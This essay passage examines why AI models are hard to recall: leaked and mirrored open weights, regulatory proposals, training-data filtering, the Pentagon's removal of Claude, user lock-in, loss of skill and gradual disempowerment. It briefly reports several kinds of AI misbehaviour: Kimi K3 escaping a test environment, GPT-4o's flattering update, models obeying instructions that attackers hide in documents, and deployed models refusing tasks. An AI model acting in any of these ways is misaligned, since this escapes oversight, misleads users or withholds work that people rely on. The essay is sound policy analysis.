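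A court can act only against people it can find and has jurisdiction over. Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is also unclear whether weights are speech under United States law. If they are, the constitution would limit what a court or agency could forbid. Licences have proved weak too. Meta's licence forbade military use, yet people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations.

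### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and Meta could no longer control who had them.

Meta asked websites to take the files down, and in March it sent GitHub, a software-sharing site, a copyright complaint about a program that downloaded the leaked weights. These requests could remove links and copies from particular sites, but the BitTorrent network had no operator who could comply. Converted copies also appeared on Hugging Face.

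Other developers were already building on LLaMA. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published software that ran the smallest version on an ordinary laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a chatbot they had made by further training the same small model for less than $600. They took their public demo offline after about a week because of the cost and because it made false statements, but they left the code and training data available, so others could make their own versions.

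In June two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks before giving out the weights. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. The leak caused no publicly known disaster, but this is weak evidence about later leaks because LLaMA was much less capable than the models of 2026.

The leak also exposes a problem with giving weights only to vetted researchers. If each of n recipients has an independent chance p of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is

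1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,000 recipients has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a model's weights, the chance of a leak is 63%. With 50 recipients, it is about 5%. A developer that wants many outsiders to study a dangerous model would do better to let them use it on the developer's own servers.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that Runway made with funding from Stability AI and published in October 2022. Developers trained the Stable Diffusion models on images from LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption.

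In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of image links used to train AI models, contained more than 3,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, took it offline and released a cleaned version eight months later. This did not change the models that developers had already trained on the original list.

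Thiel therefore urged legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion that lacked safeguards, Fortune (2023) reported. Version 1.5 stayed on its main Hugging Face page until 29 August 2024, when Runway removed it. In The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024), Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of old research models rather than as a response to the abuse images.

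Users could soon get the same model elsewhere on Hugging Face. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers a file that is "hash-identical" to the one Runway removed. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and a match means in practice that all the weights are the same. Comfy-Org, which makes image-generation software, says it keeps the model for technical reasons such as testing. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* offers another mirror, which was still online in August 2026.

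These copies were popular. Longpre and colleagues ranked the models uploaded to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. "stable-diffusion-v1-5" had 2.4% of the downloads of these models, and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" had 1.1%. The names and dates suggest that both are re-uploads of the model Runway had removed.

The mirrors were on Hugging Face, the same site as the original, and Hugging Face could have removed them and blocked files with the same hash. Peer-to-peer networks had little to do with this failure. Runway had carried out a market withdrawal, but nobody followed it with a ban. Even if hosts had been stricter, copies would have remained on people's computers, as would the many derivatives, some with no visible link to the original. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools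 for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

### What users gain

Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, nobody can take it away from its users. Users of Claude Fable 5 lost access within hours because of a dispute they had no part in. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would not have been affected. It could also keep using the same version for years, which matters if staff have spent months testing it for a particular task.

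The hospital can also process patient records without sending them to another company. Banks have similar reasons to keep their data in house. Users can adapt the model to a language or speciality that the developer neglected. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* adds that any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, and competition among sellers pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

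Safety researchers also benefit, because they can examine a model's internal workings without its developer's permission, which they would need for a closed model. Casper and colleagues mention independent studies of DeepSeek's R1, which came close to the best closed models when the Chinese company published it in January 2025.

### How much proof to ask for

The main decision about an open-weight model comes before its release, and people disagree about how sure anyone needs to be that it is safe. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Under their proposal, most models could probably stay open, but only approved researchers would get access to a model above a danger threshold, as with some medical databases. They warn against taking comfort from the lack of a catastrophe so far, because the first clear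 sign of danger might come after the dangerous model is public.

Such a standard does little if only careful developers follow it. Özcan and colleagues themselves give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and soon afterwards DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure how useful a model is for making weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but nobody could tell without shared tests.

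Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. For example, if a chatbot's advice on making a poison is no better than a library book's, withholding the chatbot doesn't protect anyone from poisoning. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured marginal risk.

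NTIA adopted the same approach and set three conditions for a marginal risk. The risk from open weights must be greater than the risk from closed weights, from other technology, and from weights that are already public. The agency added that one unsafe model's existence does not make it wise to publish another. It recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them.

That warning matters because every release changes the comparison for the next one. If regulators allow any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, then after ten releases the risk could be 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although each model passed. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every model with the risk at a fixed date, but then it might block a model that adds almost nothing to what is already public. Anthropic relied on a comparison with what was already public when it argued that Kimi K2.7,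 an open-weight model, could do much of what Fable's critics feared.

NTIA also acknowledged that most evidence comes from models already on the market. Researchers can measure what a model adds once it is published, but few outsiders have seen it when the decision about its release is made.

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press) that acting after a model's release can still be worthwhile. He opposes a general ban on open models but thinks governments should ban individual models that fail a safety assessment. Most users get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and US law can reach both. A banned model would survive in obscure parts of the internet, but ordinary companies and users would avoid it there. MacCarthy compares this with gun laws, which save lives even though some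 criminals ignore them.

The history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 partly supports him, since nobody tried the measures he recommends and the model stayed easy to find. But a ban could reduce use much more than harm. Suppose one in 1,000 users of a model intends harm. If a ban makes 95% of ordinary users give up but only half of the dangerous ones, use falls by about 95% and harm by about half. A ban would work best against impulsive misuse, such as a teenager making fake nude pictures of a classmate, and worst against a foreign intelligence service. The comparison with guns is also limited, because police who seize a gun leave one fewer in circulation, while anyone with a copy of a model can make more.

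According to Lawfare, the US government has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

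In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the Drupal software project, would let developers publish by default. He thinks a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the model makes mass deaths or similar harm to whole societies much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one to do so eventually. For everything else, he would assign duties to whoever controls a decision. Developers would test their models, hosting sites would check where files come from, and companies that build products would limit what a model can do without human approval.

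Buytaert's threshold for blocking a release leaves out a lot of harm, including abuse images and the attacks on organisations in 14 countries that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers carried out with DeepSeek's model. He would regulate hosts, products and users instead, but someone who runs a model privately may deal with no host or product company after downloading it. His second condition is also hard to meet when several developers are closely matched. Each can argue that blocking its model would achieve nothing because a rival will publish a similar one, and a government that accepts this argument from all of them will block none of their models.

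Buytaert differs most from Özcan and colleagues over what to do when the evidence is unclear. If a government wrongly blocks a release, people go without a useful model, but the government can still allow it a year later. It cannot undo a release it wrongly allowed. That is a strong reason to demand more proof before the release of a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, provided that rivals face the same rule, but a weak reason to hold back one whose likely misuse resembles what people already do with older models.

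### Substitutes for a recall

If nobody can repair a model after release, developers have to remove dangers beforehand. One approach is to filter the most dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried this in 2025 with Oxford University and the non-profit EleutherAI. They removed text related to biological weapons before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering was more than ten times as effective as defences added later at resisting attempts to restore the knowledge, and that it did not noticeably weaken the model in other ways. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

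Anthropic's researchers tried something similar in 2025 with data on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their unfiltered model answered 33.7% of a set of test questions on these subjects correctly, and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin over guessing by about a third. The test model was small and scored not far above guessing even without the filter, and a larger one might behave differently.

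Filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI in which one kind of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. In the experiment with EleutherAI, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation, for example through a web search. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can leave out much of the research on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but a model that can repair insecure software needs a lot of information about how to break into it.

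Several Chinese developers have nevertheless started to reduce their models' hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent did so with its Hy4 model in November 2026, and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Moonshot can't change the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded, even if it makes later models safer.

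A developer can also let auditors try to make the model dangerous before release. The auditors need full access, including the weights, because sending questions to the model will not show them what a user with the weights could turn it into. The UK AI Security Institute considers such audits and data filtering two of the most important measures available.

OpenAI did this work itself before it published gpt-oss. It postponed the release in July 2025, trained versions of the model for harmful biology and hacking tasks, and found that they performed worse than o3, its closed model from that spring. It concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not add substantial danger. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls this sensible but points out that OpenAI set its own standard and compared the model with a baseline that keeps changing. Hundreds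 of versions without safeguards have appeared since, which does not contradict OpenAI's conclusion, because its tests assumed that people would make them. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

The third substitute is to protect the people and systems that someone might attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for this kind of resilience because open-weight models will inevitably spread. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which protects against misuse of any model, including copies nobody knows about. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software had often missed AI-designed variants of known toxins. After an update, the software caught on average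 97% of the variants most likely to be harmful. The remaining 3% would still be a worry, and screening does not help if a supplier doesn't use it.

Ending the supply of a dangerous model still does some good, as it did with CFCs. The UK AI Security Institute notes that removing downloads slows a model's spread, and that developers can make it disappear sooner by offering a safer replacement. People who use a model for ordinary work will usually move to a better one, but those who prefer the old model because it lacks safeguards have no reason to switch.

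### Do old models become harmless?

An old model may become less dangerous as defences improve. If a model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, companies can use it or a newer model to find and repair those flaws before attackers exploit them. The old model is then of little use against anyone who has installed the repairs, but many organisations take years to do so.

Other harms don't fade this way. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is several generations behind current image generators, but an abuse image harms the child it depicts no matter how old the software is. Instructions for spreading a disease would also stay useful until there was a vaccine or a way to block the necessary materials. People may also make an old model more capable by connecting it to new tools or training it on new data.

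A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much the speed of defence matters. Suppose an open-weight model causes h harms in its first year and that better defences multiply the yearly number by r each year after that. The total over time is

h + h·r + h·r² + … = h / (1 − r)

If h is 10 and defences halve the harm every year, the total harm is 20. If they reduce it by only 10% a year, the total is 100. A perfect recall after the first year would avert 10 harms in the first case and 90 in the second, so the lack of a recall matters most where defences improve slowly.

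Defenders also get some warning, because closed models usually reach a given ability first. If they start work as soon as a closed model shows a new danger, and an equally capable open model follows g years later, the total falls to h·r^g / (1 − r):

| Time before an equal open model appears | Total harm if defences halve it each year | Total harm if defences cut it by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 |
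| 3 months | 17 | 97 |
| 1 year | 10 | 90 |

The gap has been shrinking. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, of 5 to 22 months depending on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put it at less than a year, and in August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put it at "only several months", relying on an October 2025 Epoch AI estimate of about three months on average. These estimates are all based on scores on general tests, and the gap for a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter.

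A few months is short compared with the years that drug withdrawals often take. Software companies can fix a known flaw in days, but replacing old equipment in hospitals and power stations, or getting every DNA supplier to screen its orders, takes much longer.

The gap could widen again if developers stop publishing their best models. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the Chinese government also proposed export controls in October 2026. These could cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, models with 2 trillion or more parameters, and models in the world's top ten on certain leaderboards. The draft rules would apply to future exports, and the Qwen models people had already downloaded would keep working.

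## AI built into work and infrastructure

A developer can switch off a closed-weight model within hours, but its users may have spent years arranging their work around it. Economists use the term lock-in for cases where users keep a technology despite known faults because switching would cost too much.

An AI model gradually becomes harder to replace. Programmers write software that depends on the model's particular way of answering. Armed forces, hospitals and airlines may have to certify a system again after they replace a part of it. Staff forget how they used to do the job, and new staff never learn the old method. Sometimes no other product works as well, so users who find a fault have no better alternative.

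The simple model of averted harm left this out, because it assumed that correction happens at the moment the supply stops. If users need a further time T to leave, and all of them keep using the product until then, the formula becomes:

Share averted = c·(L − T) / (D + L)

Suppose customers would use an AI model for 24 months, but someone notices a fault after the first month. If all the customers stop using it at once, they avert 23/24 of the harm, or 96%. If they need seven months to stop, they avert 16/24, or 67%. The developer could cut them off as soon as the fault is found, but they would then go seven months without something they rely on.

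A bank that depends on one supplier's AI model can switch to a rival's, but a bank that wanted to stop using AI altogether would need people who can do the work. Switching suppliers helps when the fault is limited to one model, but not when all the models share it, as they share the tendency to obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2024 Claude became the first advanced AI model on the US military's classified networks. Tiron (2026) reports in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* that no other AI system could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud until early 2026. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 5:01 pm on 27 February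 2026 to agree.

Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products immediately, but Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to switch to another provider (Judson, Wingrove and Eastland, *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*). Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon announced the formal designation on 5 March, "effective immediately", according to Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

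This was a contract dispute, not a safety recall. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on how it could use Claude, not to wrong answers, so users had little reason of their own to stop using it quickly. They also had a strong reason to wait, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's order and the military was using Claude in the war. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

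Much of this work ran through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Analysts use Maven to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. They fed this material to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, and officials used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Claude could not fire weapons itself. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described it as sitting "on top" of other software, much like a chatbot.

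A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that replacing Claude was the easy part. But developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows (chains of automated tasks). Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times.

The new systems then had to pass security reviews. One contractor told Reuters that recertification could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Kahn also worried that users, who had learned which of Claude's answers to double-check, might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones.

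Contractors had to find out where they used Claude before they could remove it. Software companies build on each other's products, so a firm may not know that a program it bought relies on Anthropic, according to *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (Breaking Defense, 2026). Franklin Turner, a government-contracts lawyer, said in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) that contractors might even struggle to rule out open-source code that came from Anthropic. Unlike a carmaker, which usually has a list of the cars that contain a faulty part, these contractors had to draw up the list themselves.

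In a memo of 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told units to remove Claude first from the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. They could keep it longer only for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists", and CBS News reported that only Davies could grant such an exemption.

Many users did not want to stop using Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. Other staff complied, and an official said some of them now searched large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

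The deadline moved twice:

| Order | Date by which Claude had to be gone |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 29 September |

The Pentagon missed the August deadline, but it had replaced that deadline months earlier. It gave no public reason. The order also took time to pass down the hierarchy, and the Air Force did not issue its own version until 21 May.

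On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On Monday 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The department gave the same statement to MeriTalk. The official was answering a question from the BBC, which had heard from several people that Claude was still in wide use. The BBC's article, which Ghana's MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also cites people who said that the department had used Claude as recently as the week before, including in operations against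 Iran. They described Claude as embedded in Maven.

Michael's account of Maven is hard to reconcile with that of the BBC's sources, unless some users kept Claude after the main system had changed. He had led the fight with Anthropic and had reason to describe the move as smooth. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and each may have known only one part of a very large department. Michael's claim in November was narrower than the October statement. When CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost. Other uses may therefore have continued.

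If Michael's 90% is roughly right, most of the work moved in a little over six months. That is much less than Saunders's 12 to 18 months, but Saunders was talking about replacing whole systems, and Palantir kept Maven.

### Two courts and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's ban while the case continued. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, partly because it did not want to make the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war. These dates come from *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026).

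The final rulings also conflict. On 27 August, the day of Hegseth's original deadline, Lin struck down the designation before her. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company notice and a hearing, and exceeded its powers. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

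Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). This was a concern only because the military had come to depend on such models. But Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its models once the military has deployed them. The company could disable Claude Fable 5 for the public within hours, but it apparently could not disable the Pentagon's copy. A deployed model can still refuse a task, which may be closer to what Katsas feared.

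Neither lawsuit obliged the Pentagon to keep Claude. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Still, the litigation probably slowed the removal. Davies's second memo came a week after Lin's March order, restarted the 180 days and dropped the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The memo looks like a response to the order, although no official has confirmed that. Contractors also knew that a judge might allow Claude again, so anyone who removed it promptly risked having to reinstall it.

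The dispute did not end with the removal. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, as he explains in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

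### Another supplier, but still AI

The Pentagon never tried to do without AI. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and Google and xAI also signed contracts. Michael said, without giving measurements, that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. An IT contractor, who also gave no measurements, had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

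Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever supplied it. Using several makes each one easier to drop, but it probably makes AI as a whole harder to give up, because staff can build even more of their work on the assumption that some model will always be available. The closest anyone came to testing work without AI was when staff went back to Excel, which the official who described it called wasteful.

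### Huawei and ZTE equipment

US telephone companies have taken far longer to remove equipment made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Congress passed a law in early 2020 to have the equipment removed, fearing that the Chinese government could use it to spy on Americans or disrupt their networks. As with Claude, the reason was distrust rather than a proven fault. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, reimburses mostly small and rural carriers for removing, destroying and replacing the equipment.

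Congress provided $1.9 billion at the end of 2020. By 2022 the FCC had worked out that the job would cost $4.98 billion, so it could pay carriers only about 40% of their approved costs. Some carriers put the work off because they could not pay the rest themselves. Congress did not close the $3.08 billion gap until December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow the money.

Each carrier was supposed to finish within a year of its first payment, but the FCC has granted one six-month extension after another because carriers lacked money, parts or crews. By early 2024 only a handful of the 126 approved projects were complete, and many carriers were still at work in 2025. A carrier has to keep its old network running while it builds the new one and moves its customers over, because the old network may be the only one in the area that can connect an emergency call.

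The average approved project cost about $40 million. The military's lock-in to Claude was mild by comparison. The Pentagon had to rebuild software and retrain people, but it didn't have to remove equipment from towers, and rival suppliers already had finished products. An AI model built into the control system of a power station would be more like the telephone networks, because engineers would have to replace it while the station kept running.

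### Seventy-eight minutes

A faulty product can also do its damage so quickly that withdrawing it hardly helps. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update for the Windows version. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

The update contained a detection rule that referred to 21 pieces of data, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed at each restart before they could download the corrected file. A technician had to start each of these computers in a special mode and delete the bad file, often after typing a 48-digit key to unlock the disk.

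Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is about 109,000 for every minute the update was available. The estimate relies on crash reports that customers choose to send, so the true number is probably higher. Six days later, CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of the Windows computers running Falcon were online again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and hospitals postponed operations.

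OpenAI took days to roll back its flattering version of GPT-4o, but the rollback reached every user. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update much faster, but that protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Among those that had, the share repaired started near zero and rose only as fast as people could get to the machines.

The harm depended on which machines failed as well as how many. Airlines and hospitals bought Falcon to protect computers they could not work without, and many had no way to carry on when those computers failed.

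### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI said it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and that only 0.1% of daily users were still choosing it. It did so on 13 February, despite petitions and an online #keep4o campaign.

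Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. OpenAI does not publish its number of daily users, but if it were 500 million, 0.1% would be 500,000 people.

Huiqian Lai's *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026) uses 1,482 social media posts to study the protest of August 2025. Some users had built GPT-4o into their professional work. Others had become attached to it as a companion and did not accept a more capable model as a substitute. Taking away the choice without warning also turned individual complaints into a collective protest. People who post about a product are not typical of its users, so the study is better evidence of why people protested than of how common such attachment is.

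Some users stayed loyal to GPT-4o despite its well-known faults. In November 2025, months after the flattering update, users and bereaved families filed seven lawsuits in California blaming the model for suicides and delusions. OpenAI still kept it on sale for six months after first giving in to customers' objections.

### Do people lose the skill?

A hospital that switched off a faulty AI system would need doctors who can manage without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The doctors did not use the AI every time, so the researchers could compare their unaided examinations before and after the centres introduced it.

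| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found a precancerous growth |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the AI had made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it.

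The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because it shows that doctors found fewer growths with AI than they had found alone a few months earlier. Other trials show that such systems raise detection, so something else may have changed, perhaps the patients or the workload. The AI was not assigned at random, and the study covers only about three months before and three months after its introduction.

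Randomised experiments offer better evidence that people fail to learn. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in research for Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test of the material, compared with 67% for those without. The test came straight after a single task, so it did not measure the effect of years of use.

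Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm to exam results. A workplace could therefore, in principle, choose AI tools that help its staff learn.

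Some skills last without much practice. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that they could still fly by hand quite well even if they seldom did so. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the cockpit computers usually handled, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was.

Staff turnover can remove a skill even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's radiologists leave each year and their successors have only ever worked with AI. The share who have done the job without it falls from 100% to 59% after five years and 35% after ten. Few employers would notice while the AI kept working.

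### Gradual Disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power, through a long series of decisions to replace people with AI, each of which seems sensible.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons economies and governments serve people. People vote and choose what to buy. Less visibly, companies need them as workers, and states need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these people can strike, resign or refuse an order. If AI systems come to do this work more cheaply, institutions can neglect people's wishes with less harm to themselves. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state in this position to one that lives on oil revenue and so needs its citizens' consent less.

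Competition makes it hard to stop relying on AI. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that holds back may fall behind its rivals. Losses of human influence can also reinforce each other. If most income comes from AI, the companies that own it can spend more on politics, and new laws may then remove protections for human work. By the time most people want to reverse this, they may no longer have the bargaining power to insist on it.

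A serious objection is that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to loss of control. City dwellers depend completely on farmers, for example, but farmers don't rule them. If AI systems reliably do what their users ask, people could use them to notice that their influence was shrinking, organise and change the law. Owners would still have their shares, and citizens would still have their votes. For dependence to cause a loss of control, critics say, either the AI must fail to follow instructions, which is a more familiar problem, or people must knowingly allow themselves to lose power.

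Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that obedient AI does not settle conflicts between the people it obeys. Each company's system can serve its owners faithfully while the systems together push workers out, and no single user can end the competition. The objector can answer that laws and treaties exist to restrain such competition, and that they did so when governments phased out CFCs. The paper describes a mechanism but does not measure how far it has gone, so the disagreement rests mostly on judgments about politics.

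Past withdrawals give the objector only limited support, because substitutes were available. Drivers gave up leaded petrol because they could fill up with unleaded, refrigerator makers could use other gases, and the Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok. A country that wanted to take AI out of its hospitals or its tax office would need trained people to replace it, and training a radiologist takes more than ten years.

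## Choosing whether to release what cannot be recalled

A technology is easiest to reject before anyone depends on it, but at that stage nobody can predict its social effects well enough to justify restricting it. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. The British historian of science David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology* (1980).

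*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become visible as companies deploy it, scale it up and build it into the economy, and that the same process makes the technology hard to change.

People can know more about a technology's risks early on than the dilemma implies. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died while making the lead additive for petrol, and several public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would spread lead through the cities. Officials allowed the sale because nobody could prove harm at low doses, and Americans went on breathing in lead for half a century. Late control can also be easier than the dilemma implies, since governments ended CFC production decades after it began.

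### Choices that stay correctable

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised choosing technologies that people could correct later. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the damage is small and they can soon repair it. He also wanted societies to keep several alternatives available, so that dropping one would not be a disaster.

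In a later book, *The Management of Scale* (1992), he listed features that make a technology inflexible, such as large units, long construction times, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure. A country that builds ten small power stations one after another can change the last seven if the third has a fault, but if it puts the same money into one huge station, it finds the fault only after it has spent all the money.

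Flexibility can cost more, since ten small power stations may produce more expensive electricity than one large one. It also requires people to agree that something has gone wrong. The company that sells a product and the neighbours who live with its pollution may judge the product very differently, and Collingridge's rule doesn't settle who decides. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, re-examine his work in light of such questions about who is responsible and accountable for innovation.

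By Collingridge's standard, a closed-weight chatbot is an unusually correctable product, and an open-weight model is close to the opposite.

### What waiting is worth

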